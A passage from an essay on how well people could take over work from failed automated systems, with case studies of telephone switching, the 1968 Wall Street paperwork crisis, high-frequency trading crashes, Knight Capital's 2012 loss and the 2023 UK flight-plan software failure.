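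In the 1930s a return to manual switching would have been much easier. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted to dial by 1940. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked there as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once. They also traced individual operators from one census to the next, ten years later. Because women usually changed their names when they married, they used family trees that descendants had built on the genealogy site FamilySearch. They followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

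Operators in the converted cities were less likely to still be operators ten years later, and less likely to be working at all, especially if they were older. Those who did work were more likely to have lower-paying jobs. In the next generation, young women who might have become operators found jobs as secretaries, typists and food service workers, and their overall employment rate did not fall.

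A company that wanted its operators back would therefore have found many of them gone, but it could probably have trained replacements. Telephone companies already replaced up to 40 percent of their operators every year. The work took months of practice to master, and many suitable recruits had jobs in nearby offices. Some experienced operators also stayed, because dial cities still needed them for long-distance, information and emergency calls. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that a conversion cut the total number of operators by nearly half, so a company that reversed its decision the next day would have had a volume gap of about 2.

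Equipment would probably have been a bigger obstacle. Workers could switch an exchange from manual to dial in a few minutes, but only after two or three years of preparation. Going back would have meant restoring switchboards, directories and handsets. Operators remained available for longer. According to Price, their number rose to about 342,000 by the middle of the century, fell below 250,000 by 1960 and was 40,000 in 1984. SPARK Museum's *A Nation United by Telephone* adds another million at private switchboards in 1950, which is hard to believe because the 1940 census found only 41,000 operators outside the telephone industry.

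Telephone operators lost bargaining power before their numbers fell. Feigenbaum and Gross count nearly a hundred operator strikes between 1900 and 1920, and a strike could shut down almost all telephone service in a city. Once callers could dial local numbers themselves, a strike could do much less damage. Cities with operators' unions were somewhat more likely to convert to dial service by 1940, though city size mattered far more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence when systems no longer need their labour. This case fits their argument well, even though trained operators were still plentiful.

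### Why few people want the operators back

Switching a call takes little judgement. The caller chooses the number, and the connection is either right or wrong. A caller who reaches the wrong person knows within seconds and can hang up and try again. Nobody needs to inspect the machine's decisions, because it only connects the number the caller chose.

Automatic switching also removed the operator, who could abuse the job. According to a story that Price treats as industry lore, Strowger invented his switch after discovering that the local operator, the wife of a rival undertaker, was steering his customers to her husband. Whether or not the story is true, independent companies did advertise automatic service as more confidential.

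Callers lost some personal service when dialling replaced operators. In the early decades an operator might know her 50 to 100 customers by name, take messages for them, wake them in the morning and look around town for people who weren't answering. Bell managers thought that dialling moved work onto the customer, and they were partly right. Callers took over some of the operator's work, but other parts, such as taking messages, largely disappeared. People kept the work that needed judgement for longer, and they still answer emergency calls, but machines took over some of that work too. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker expected that no machine in the foreseeable future would handle the variety of calls that operators still dealt with. The Bell System installed its first permanent fully electronic switching system the following year.

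Errors in connecting telephone calls do less harm and are easier to notice than errors in most other automated functions. When a bank's software lets a fraudulent payment through, the customer may not notice for weeks. People disagree about which posts a website should remove, and a reviewer who approves a faulty change to a program may learn of the fault only when the program fails. People may want to take such decisions back from machines even when the machines are running normally, but telephone users seldom have a reason to want this.

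Telephone companies also converted one exchange at a time over almost sixty years. If the new equipment in one town failed, operators in the next town could still connect calls. The slow pace also gave callers time to learn to dial. A bank that moves all its payments to a single program over one weekend has neither advantage.

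## Stock trading, from the overloaded clerks of 1968 to trades in microseconds

Unlike AT&T, which began replacing its operators while it could still hire more, New York's stockbrokers kept hiring clerks until the volume of paperwork was out of control, and then bought computers in a hurry. Later, computers took over the trading itself and made it faster than anyone could follow.

### How clerks settled a trade

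In the 1960s two brokers could agree a trade quickly on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, but the buyer had to wait for a paper certificate. The seller's side delivered the old certificate, signed and notarised, and the buyer's side sent it to a transfer agent, usually a large bank, which recorded the new owner and issued a new certificate. *Certificates and Computers* (Wells, 2000) counts as many as 68 steps in one purchase or sale. Few certificates covered more than 100 shares, so a buyer of 500 usually received five. By one estimate, companies listed on the exchange had to issue 100 million new certificates in 1968.

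Brokers' clerks also kept two sets of books, one for cash and one for securities. The securities books had to balance separately for each company, because a spare hundred shares of General Motors could not make up for a missing hundred of Ford. The two sets had to agree at the end of each day.

Clearing companies attached to the exchanges saved some of this work by netting, which means offsetting purchases against sales. A broker who had sold 10,000 Ford shares and bought 9,000 on the same day delivered only 1,000. But nobody netted trades in the over-the-counter market, where dealers across the country did business by telephone. Each of those trades required its own certificate delivery, usually by mail, and they accounted for as much as three quarters of the deliveries that were more than 30 days late.

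### The paperwork crisis of 1967 to 1970

About 5 million shares a day changed hands on the New York Stock Exchange in 1965. A study that the exchange commissioned that year forecast 10 million by 1975. Trading reached that level in 1967 and passed 12 million in 1968. Volume had never risen three years in a row since the 1880s, so brokers expected a lull. Hiring clerks therefore seemed safer than leasing computers, because a firm could dismiss clerks when business fell but could not easily get out of a lease.

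In May 1968 the exchange estimated that its members employed 28,000 clerical workers, up from 22,000 eighteen months earlier, and needed 9,000 more. The volume gap was therefore about 1.3, much smaller than the gap of 12 at the bank, but it still did a lot of damage because unfinished work carried over to the next day. The value of securities that brokers had failed to deliver on time rose from $2.67 billion in April 1968 to $4.12 billion in December.

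Efforts to close the gap made some of the work worse. Clerks worked ten or twelve hours a day, six or seven days a week, and half of them left each year. One executive complained that new recruits could not do simple arithmetic. Mistakes multiplied, and each took time to trace. In May 1968 Lehman Brothers found that it held $473 million of securities whose owners it could not identify, and owed its clients $219 million of securities it could not find. By the end of the year it had sorted out all but $7 million of this. Confusion also spread between firms, since even a broker with perfect books had to wait for certificates from disorganized firms.

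The exchanges then tried to reduce trading by closing ninety minutes early, for nine days in the summer of 1967 and again for several weeks from 22 January 1968. Time's *Wall Street Speeding It Up* (1968) reported that average volume fell by 24.5 percent to 9.6 million shares a day after the second change, and a committee of industry leaders noted a "substantial" drop in late deliveries. Investors' worries about the economy and Vietnam also contributed to the fall in trading.

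In June 1968 the exchanges began closing every Wednesday. The day after the first closure, investors traded a record 21.35 million shares in New York, according to Time's *Wall Street*. William Jaenike, who later ran the industry's central depository, recalled in DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*, "All it did was push the volume into the remaining trading days and hours." He was mostly right about trading, but clerks did get a day without new paperwork. Late deliveries of all kinds rose until December, while those more than 30 days late fell from $837 million in July to $620 million. Exchange executives suspected that some back-office staff treated Wednesday as a holiday.

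The New York exchange also restricted individual firms. By June 1968 it had capped the volume, limited the advertising or ordered the closing of branches of 47 brokers, more than a tenth of the members who dealt with the public. This seems a fairer way to cut demand than closing the market for everyone, because firms that kept their records in order could carry on while those with the worst backlogs had to slow down.

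### Computers, failed firms and the central depository

By late 1968 most Wall Street firms had decided to automate. Members of the exchange spent $28.5 million on computers in 1966 and $100 million in each of 1969 and 1970. Many installed them badly. Brokers often stopped keeping records by hand on the day the computer came into use, and a few dismissed their senior clerks, who cost the most. If the program then failed, the firm had no manual system to fall back on, and its records were left with a gap. McDonnell & Co., with more than 50,000 customers, spent $3 million on a system that did not work. By late 1968 it had 4,500 errors in customer accounts.

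In 1969 and 1970 more than a hundred member firms, a sixth of the total, disappeared through merger or liquidation. This was partly because commission income fell 21 percent in 1969 and many firms had invested their limited capital in shares, which then dropped. But Wells considers the paperwork the main cause, because it left firms unable to tell what they owned, owed or spent. Robert Haack, the exchange's president, estimated that bad records accounted for 90 percent of the money the exchange spent on liquidating the first ten firms to fail.

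Computers could balance the books, but someone still had to carry paper certificates around Manhattan. To avoid this, the exchange opened its Central Certificate Service in February 1969, which held brokers' certificates and transferred ownership by changing an entry in its own records. The service broke down within weeks and did not fully resume taking new deposits until August. It also depended on changes to state laws, most of which required a certificate as proof of ownership. By 1971 its managers estimated that it had cut the number of certificates brokers handled by 75 percent. In 1973 it became the Depository Trust Company, which still holds most American shares.

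The depository reduced the number of steps in each trade, which hiring more staff could not have done. Late deliveries fell to $780 million by July 1970, partly because trading had slowed. They fell slightly again in March 1971, even though it was the busiest month in the exchange's history until then.

### Could clerks settle today's trades?

During the weeks of early closing, brokers with fewer than 28,000 clerks made progress on late deliveries while about 10 million shares a day traded on the New York exchange. That exchange handled over half of all American share trading, so the whole market was probably under 20 million shares a day. If Americans now trade 15 billion shares a day, which is probably low for 2026, the market is about 750 times as large. At the old rate it would need roughly 21 million clerks, or one in eight American workers. Recruiting them would take years, and half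 would leave each year if the work was as unpleasant as it was in 1968.

This figure overstates the work because many of today's trades come from firms that buy and resell the same shares within seconds, and netting cancels most of those trades before delivery. But even if netting left only a fiftieth of the work, brokers would need about 420,000 clerks, a volume gap of 15 if they still had the 28,000 of 1968. Netting also requires a record of every trade, so machines would still have to do the recording, which is the first and largest step.

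The clerks of 1968 could settle about 0.13 percent of today's volume. That might be enough for people who buy shares and hold them for decades, but not for the funds, banks and dealers whose business depends on cheap trading. Computers were part of the reason volume grew. A computer costs about the same busy or idle, so each extra trade lowered the average cost, and brokers who had bought computers looked for more trades. In October 1987 the New York exchange handled a record 608 million shares in a day. The Los Angeles Times article *Computers Sped Trades Despite Crisis Volume* found no significant breakdown that week at the major exchanges or big brokers, apart from the Pacific Stock Exchange.

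### Trades that people cannot follow

In 1968 the clerks in the back offices were overwhelmed, but the trading floor coped fairly well because brokers there had only to agree on a price and a quantity. Computers have since taken over that step as well, and people would be too slow to take it back.

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) used price data with millisecond timing to search many US stocks on several exchanges between 2006 and 2011 for large moves in one direction that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520, or about 12 to 15 on an average trading day. It also found that behaviour changed abruptly at durations below about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes, which it interprets as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

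The simplest human reaction takes about 231 milliseconds, so a person with a finger on a button could in principle respond before a 650-millisecond crash ended. The speed gap, or response time divided by the duration of the crash, is 0.36. But that person would already have to know that the fall was an error and which stock to stop. If judging this takes a minute, the gap is at least 92.

The timing alone does not prove that machines caused these crashes. A single large order, from a person or a machine, can use up all the nearby offers in a thinly traded stock within milliseconds. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events in the US market over different years and concluded that liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers near the current price, plays the dominant role. They also found similar patterns of recovery from year to year. They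 studied these events partly because algorithmic trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene and steady the market.

People also see events late and in clumps. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of trading in one stock, Suncor, on an otherwise typical day. Each exchange's trades reached the system-wide feed after a different delay, and successive trades sometimes appeared there at the same instant. Anyone watching the feed would have had trouble telling which trade caused which.

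Races between trading firms give a more exact measure of speed. When a share's price moves, offers posted at the old price are briefly out of date. Fast firms try to trade on those offers before the firms that posted them can cancel. The exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Economists call the profit from winning such a race latency arbitrage, and a firm can earn it without any view about what the company is worth.

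Ordinary market data show only the winner of each race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the messages, including the failed attempts. Their data cover 2.2 billion messages about FTSE 350 shares on the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each of the hundred largest stocks had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

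The simplest human reaction is 23,000 to 46,000 times too slow for such a race. London also received about 51 million messages a day, and just reading them, at five seconds each, would have taken nearly 12,000 people.

Few firms can compete at this speed. Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the races won and lost. The average race was worth only about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move), but races in the world's stock markets were worth a total of roughly $5 billion a year.

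### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes, on top of earlier losses, and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints its executive summary.

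The market was already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts partly by hand, but the program finished in twenty minutes.

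High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the first contracts and then resold them. Their trading raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders enter, change and cancel orders, but it owns the exchange and so has an interest in that explanation. In testimony, CME Group said that the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. An alert trader can press a button in five seconds but has far too little time to find out why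 a market is collapsing. The pause probably worked by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another and giving other orders time to arrive.

People played a larger part in what happened next, in individual shares. As prices fell, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically so that staff could assess whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume and had to trade only some of their usual securities.

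With so few buyers left, sell orders were matched with token offers that nobody had meant seriously. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled them that evening. Most prices were normal again by about 3 p.m., once people had checked their data and returned to the market.

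The firms' staff thus needed about 15 minutes to reach a broadly correct answer, roughly 60 times as long as the last 15 seconds of the fall in futures. The clerks of 1968 would have needed about a hundred trading days to settle the 2 billion shares that traded between 2:40 and 3:00.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, on 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital had much more time to act and still lost almost everything it could lose. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

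Knight had updated the software that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, that split a large order into small ones. Knight had since moved the code that counted how many shares had already been bought or sold. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., new orders switched the old function on, and without the count it did not stop when an order was filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

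The account where these positions collected had a limit of $2 million. If the positions grew evenly, they passed that limit in less than a second. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its monitoring tool relied on people to watch the screen, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions at the opening but could not tell what was causing them. While the system was still trading, the technology team tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too.

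Speed explains only part of this loss. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the fault. That was enough time to look into an error message, but nobody acted on them. If the loss grew steadily, disconnecting the router within a minute of the opening might have kept it to about $10 million. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The router carried only about 1 percent of US trading, so switching it off would have done little more than inconvenience customers.

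The table compares these cases. The third column uses the 231-millisecond reaction time, and the last assumes that a person needs one minute to understand a problem and act on it.

| Event | Time allowed | Speed gap, pressing a button | Speed gap, one-minute decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical race in London, 2015 | 5 to 10 microseconds | 23,000 to 46,000 | 6 to 12 million |
| Ultrafast crash, 2006 to 2011 | under 0.65 seconds | 0.36 or more | 92 or more |
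| Knight passes its own limit, 2012 | 0.8 seconds | 0.3 | 74 |
| Last plunge in futures, 2010 | 15 seconds | 0.02 | 4 |
| Knight's whole loss, 2012 | 45 minutes | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Knight's staff could have prevented most of the loss, though not the first breach of the limit. Automatic limits are suited to preventing such a breach, but people can contain the loss afterward only if they have permission to shut the system down before knowing the cause.

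### When the people or the machines are missing

In March 2020 the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor because of the Covid-19 pandemic and ran entirely on computers for about two months. By then the people on the floor did a small part of the exchange's work, chiefly around the auctions that set each share's opening and closing price. It is harder to tell from the closure how much they improve those prices, because the market reached its lowest point of the year on the day the floor shut, and trading would probably have become calmer and cheaper in the following weeks even if the floor had stayed open.

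In November 2025, on the night after Thanksgiving, the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago that housed CME's trading systems. Trading in futures on shares, government bonds, oil and currencies stopped for more than ten hours. Brokers had once traded such contracts by shouting in CME's pits, but CME had since closed almost all of them. Nobody could have found enough trained people to fill the pits overnight, and traders in the remaining pits would have lacked the up-to-date prices their customers now depend on. Everyone had to wait for the repair, though the failure was less disruptive because it fell in a holiday week, when few people wanted to trade.

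The London Metal Exchange did bring people back. Dealers there trade copper, aluminium and other metals by shouting across a circle of red seats called the Ring, with a five-minute session for each metal. The exchange suspended the Ring in March 2020, moved its pricing to computers, and in early 2021 proposed closing the Ring permanently. Many members objected, and dealers returned in September 2021 to set the official midday prices, which metal producers and buyers use in their contracts. The exchange kept its closing prices electronic.

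The London exchange could return to human dealers because it gave them a narrow job, setting one price for each metal at a fixed time each day. A few firms' dealers can do this, and the exchange had kept the room, the rules and enough of the dealers. They could not have replaced the electronic market that runs for most of the day. CME's customers needed prices for hundreds of contracts at all hours, and a similar ring would have covered very few of those contracts.

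### Slowing the market down

Regulators and exchanges can slow a market that people can't keep up with. A circuit breaker halts trading after a large price move. On 6 May 2010 the market-wide US circuit breakers did not trigger, Investment Executive reported. Regulators then added pauses for single shares. The first version stopped trading in a share whose price moved more than 10 percent in five minutes, according to a CFTC transcript from that November. It began with the companies in the S&P 500 and soon covered about a thousand large companies and several hundred funds.

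Today a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 halts all US share trading for fifteen minutes, unless it comes late in the day. This happened on four days in March 2020. In 2010, trading firms took about fifteen minutes to check their data and resume trading, so a halt of that length brings the speed gap for this sort of decision down to about 1, compared with about 180 for a five-second pause.

Stopping one exchange can make a crash worse if others keep trading. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in any of its shares whose price moved too sharply, but its competitors had no such rule. Regulators' early hypothesis was that this mismatch deepened that year's crash because orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers. Euromoney's *FX comment* thought this was obvious. Halts can also encourage people to sell before trading stops. Closing a market postpones much of the demand for it,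 as the rush on the Thursday after the first Wednesday closure in 1968 showed.

Some exchange operators prefer price limits, which let trading continue but block any trade outside a set range. A spokesman for BATS, then the third-largest US stock platform, told Gordon and Wagner (2010) of the Associated Press that such limits prevented erroneous trades better than circuit breakers. Price limits would have blocked the sales at a penny, but they don't give anyone time to think, and they can also block a genuine price when bad news arrives.

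Speed bumps and batch auctions are meant to limit the races between machines. A speed bump delays incoming orders by a fixed amount. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second, about 1/660 of a human reaction time, so that it can update some of its customers' prices before a faster firm exploits them. Delaying every message equally doesn't change which firm is first. An exchange can instead delay only the firms trying to trade on old prices, which gives the others time to withdraw their offers, but then investors complain that the prices on the screen disappear when they try to use them.

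A frequent batch auction collects all orders that arrive within a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and trades them together at a single price. Arriving a few microseconds early no longer helps, so firms have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate these races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17 percent. The races now act as a tax of about 0.005 percent on trading, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. The saving would be too small for most investors to notice, but the six firms that dominate the races would notice the loss, which may be one reason the idea has made slow progress.

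Batch auctions also have practical difficulties. If only one exchange adopted them, it could lose customers to competitors that trade continuously, and traders could not rely on buying a share in one market at the instant they sold a related one elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020 after years of running auctions every few seconds.

Neither reform would put people back in charge of individual trades. An auction every tenth of a second is still faster than a person can press a button. An exchange that gave people a minute for each decision could hold only one auction a minute, and one that gave them the fifteen minutes they needed in 2010 could hold only 26 in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The wait would matter little to a pension fund, but dealers who promise to buy whenever investors want to sell would have to hold unwanted shares for up to a quarter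 of an hour before selling them, and they would charge investors for the risk. Software would also still have to settle the trades, because slower auctions alone would not reduce the 15 billion shares traded each day to a number that clerks could handle.

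## The UK flight plan failure of 28 August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers stopped. Staff took over but could enter only about one plan for every thirteen that the software normally processed, and airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights. This is a smaller case than share trading, and the company responsible, which later worked out the cost, could have hired enough people to keep up with its software.

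### What controllers need a flight plan for

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace must first file a flight plan giving the aircraft's type, speed, callsign and intended route. In Europe the plan goes to Eurocontrol, which manages air traffic across the continent and forwards the plan to every country on the route. In Britain it goes to NATS, the company that controls aircraft flying between airports. NATS handles around 2 million flights a year, according to its *Air Traffic Control system update*.

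Controllers use flight plans to identify aircraft entering their part of the sky and to see where each is heading. Other systems use the plans to predict which aircraft will come too close together. A controller who gets a call from an aircraft without a plan has to enter its details while keeping the other aircraft apart.

Before a flight plan reaches a controller, NATS's processing software picks out the part of the route that crosses UK airspace and translates it into a format that the company's older flight data system can read. According to NATS, software took over most of this work from people in 2004. The version that failed came into use in 2018.

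### How one plan stopped both systems

At 08:32 the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol had added waypoints, which are named positions along the route, as it normally does. The software searched the airline's original plan for the waypoint where the flight would leave UK airspace. Neither that waypoint nor the next one was there, so the software tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. It found DVL, but in the airline's plan the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the flight seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it.

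The software could not interpret this route and shut itself off, as designed, to avoid giving controllers false information. The backup ran the same software on separate hardware, received the same plan and shut itself off too. Both stopped within about 20 seconds.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed an independent panel, which reported on the failure in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The airline had filed a valid plan, and the software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of waypoints. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that requirement when writing the program.

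In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it would have set the plan aside for a person and carried on with the other plans. When the supplier rewrote the software in 2021, it left out the check that did this. Before the rewrite, one member of staff would have dealt with the same plan in a few minutes.

### What seven terminals could do

Staff at NATS's control centre in Swanwick, in southern England, could type plans directly into the flight data system at seven terminals. They normally did this only for the few plans that the software rejected. The CAA review puts the terminals' capacity at about 60 plans an hour. The software processes 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak.

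At 60 plans an hour, seven people spend an average of seven minutes on each plan. At that rate, 800 plans an hour would keep about 93 people typing at once. The volume gap is 93 divided by 7, or about 13, and it ranges from 12 at 700 plans an hour to 15 at 900. A plan normally reaches the flight data system four hours before a controller needs it, so the speed gap is far below 1 and more staff would have helped.

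Typing alone probably took less than seven minutes per plan. NATS found that all incoming plans reached staff through one receiving terminal connected to a single printer. The plans were in a different format from the usual one, so staff had to translate them as they typed. Adding typists would have required a better way to receive the plans as well as more keyboards. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, had two more terminals, but its staff were trained only to make minor changes. At seven minutes per plan, two extra terminals would have raised capacity from 60 plans an hour to about 77.

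Some press reports are said to give a normal rate of about 400 an hour, which probably refers to flights rather than flight plans. NATS's first limit was 360 flights an hour, which it described as about 75 percent of expected demand, so it must have expected about 480. NATS (2023) counted 5,500 flights that operated that day and estimated that airlines had cancelled more than 1,500. If nearly all of these 7,000 flights fell within 18 hours, the average was about 390 an hour. Dividing 400 flights by 60 plans gives a ratio of less than 7, but this mixes two different counts, and the software probably handles more plans than flights because airlines amend their plans.

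### Why four hours of stored plans lasted about two

When the software stopped, the flight data system still held the plans for the next four hours. Unlike the bank's payments, flight plans change while they are stored, because aircraft take off late, change route or fly at a different height. Nobody was updating the plans, so they became steadily less accurate.

At 800 plans an hour, four hours of storage is about 3,200 plans. If just one in twenty changed each hour, staff would have had to enter 160 changes an hour, nearly three times what they could manage. They therefore dealt first with aircraft already in the air and left most new plans until later. NATS told the panel that with its present manual capacity it would have to restrict flights after about two hours, however many plans it had stored. A bigger store would mostly add out-of-date plans.

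NATS also had to act early because it could not restrict every flight. Its limits hold aircraft on the ground only at airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, so an aircraft that has already left New York will arrive whatever the limit. Not everyone at NATS understood this at the time, and some staff expected to need restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

### From 360 flights an hour to 30

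NATS called Eurocontrol at 10:43, and the first limit took effect at 11:00. The table compares each limit with the 480 flights an hour that NATS seems to have expected.

| In force from | Flights allowed per hour | Share of expected demand |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 | 75 percent |
| 12:30 | 60 | 13 percent |
| 13:00 | 30 | 6 percent |

The last limit was only half the number of plans that staff could type in an hour. Staff first had to deal with a growing number of messages from neighbouring countries' controllers about aircraft due to enter UK airspace within 30 to 40 minutes. Airlines also tend to change more plans during a disruption to get round it, which adds to the typing. As in the paperwork crisis of 1968, the failure created extra work for the people trying to cope with it.

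NATS staff eased the limits by going through the waiting aircraft and exempting 365 flights that controllers could handle safely. They gave priority to flights with a special need, as London hospitals later did with blood tests. About three quarters of the day's planned flights operated, and NATS found no safety incident caused by the failure.

The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people, about 300,000 of them through cancelled flights. The software was working again by 14:27 and NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03, but airlines had already cancelled much of the evening's schedule because nobody could tell them when the software would be fixed. At 20:30, Gatwick Airport expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so. Some travellers did not get home until the following weekend because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and other flights were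 full.

Demand reduction started quickly in this case but took much longer to undo. The panel asked whether airlines should have delayed more flights and cancelled fewer, but almost everyone it spoke to, including passenger representatives, thought more uncertainty would have made things worse.

### The price of closing the gap

The panel asked NATS whether it could expand manual entry. NATS replied that about 200 additional staff, rostered day and night for the busiest seven months, could provide 80 percent of the software's capacity. It put the cost at £10.75 million a year, or about £54,000 per person.

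The estimate looks reasonable, if slightly optimistic. Eighty percent of 800 plans an hour is 640, which at seven minutes each would need about 75 people at once, 68 more than the existing seven. Someone who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so filling those 68 places around the clock would take about 285 staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The 200 staff in NATS's estimate would fill about 48 places and would have to enter each plan in about five minutes. Better equipment might make that possible, and NATS would need fewer staff at night.

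The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines. The extra staff would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented all the losses from one such failure every seven to nine years. But they would not prevent all of them, because losing even a fifth of capacity on a busy day causes long delays. If they prevented half the losses, they would have to do so about once every four years to pay for themselves.

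The software had run for almost five years before both systems stopped, so on cost alone the decision about the staff is closer than it first appears. However, one failure is very little evidence of how often to expect another, and NATS has since corrected the fault that caused this one. The staff would also help only when this software failed, and NATS runs about 270 systems.

NATS also objected on safety grounds, telling the panel that typing so many plans by hand would bring a higher error rate and an unacceptable risk. Neither NATS nor the panel published an error rate, so the claim is hard to check, but the reasoning is sound. If typists made a serious mistake in one plan out of a hundred, controllers would receive a wrong plan less than once an hour at 60 plans an hour, and more than six times an hour at 640. At the higher rate, they would also have far more aircraft to keep apart.

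Keeping 200 people in practice would also be difficult, because the software rejects only a few plans on an ordinary day. NATS said engineers would struggle to stay expert if they spent their time on call and did no project work. The same must apply to typists who might wait years for a failure.

The panel accepted NATS's case on safety and cost, and agreed that manual entry should not grow until it could largely replace the software. But it thought NATS could do more than it had. Its first recommendation was that NATS review its fallback arrangements so that flights can continue without restrictions for as long as possible, and with as few as possible after that.

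NATS chose to leave this gap open. Before the failure, it had provided terminals to correct a few plans and keep aircraft safe, not to keep traffic moving. Afterwards, NATS and the panel both considered the cost of doing more and decided against it. That decision seems defensible, but it means the next long failure of the same software would probably ground many flights again.

### Who pays for the fallback

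NATS had little financial reason to pay for extra staff. It expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its 2023 delay targets, all because of this failure. Extra staff would cost £10.75 million a year, so the penalties alone would justify them only if NATS expected about six such failures every year. The failure cost airlines around 36 times as much as NATS's penalty, but they had no direct say in how many people NATS trained to type in flight plans.

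The panel called the penalty relatively modest and recommended that the CAA strengthen NATS's incentives to provide a reliable service as well as a safe one. It did not want NATS to pay for all the damage, because a large failure could cost more than the company could reasonably bear, and NATS would raise its charges to airlines to cover the risk. NATS argued that large liabilities might discourage it from restricting flights when necessary for safety. The panel disagreed because safety already comes first in the company's licence and culture.

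### A faster repair instead of more typists

Ending the failure sooner could have achieved much of what the extra typists would have done. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the software it received the same plan and shut down again. The specialist on call was at home and took about an hour and a half to reach Swanwick. Nobody contacted the supplier until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. Its engineers found a solution within about half an hour, and the software was processing plans again in under two hours.

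If NATS had called the supplier at 09:06, when it first rang the specialist, the same sequence would have ended at about 11:00, while the stored plans were still usable. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since the supplier worked faster because NATS's engineers had already ruled out several causes. Even so, calling earlier would have taken almost no effort.

Engineers cost more than typists, but they can help with many kinds of failure. NATS estimated that keeping such specialists on site at both centres at all times would take 102 more engineers, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this hard to justify all year round but recommended that NATS match its engineering cover to the volume of air traffic, with more specialists on site in summer.

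### What NATS has changed since

Immediately after the failure, NATS added a filter to catch similar plans before they reached the software, and installed a permanent correction on 19 September 2023. It also began reviewing when staff should call in the supplier. Its investigators recommended finding ways to type plans faster and considering whether to train the Prestwick staff. There seems to be no public account of whether NATS has raised its manual capacity as a result, or how it responded to the panel's first recommendation.

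Changing how the software handles errors would help more than adding a few terminals. The panel believed that the system should have been able to isolate a plan it could not process, and in July 2024 the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure the software keeps running when it meets unforeseen errors. Staff would then handle only the plans the software could not process, and seven terminals would easily be enough for that.

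NATS intends to replace both the processing software and the older flight data system. It once aimed to do this by 2015, but by the time of the panel's report the target was 2030. The panel expected the staff who know how to maintain the old systems to have retired by then, so a further delay would mean losing their skills on top of the volume gap that NATS has already decided to accept.

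## Outages in which people took the work back by hand

When NATS's software failed, staff could enter about one flight plan for every thirteen the software normally processed. In three other outages, all caused by cyberattacks, people recovered very different shares of the work. Ukrainian power companies reconnected all their customers within about six hours. The shipping company Maersk kept roughly four fifths of its containers moving, though not all by hand. A London laboratory could test only 4 percent of the blood samples that family doctors normally sent it.

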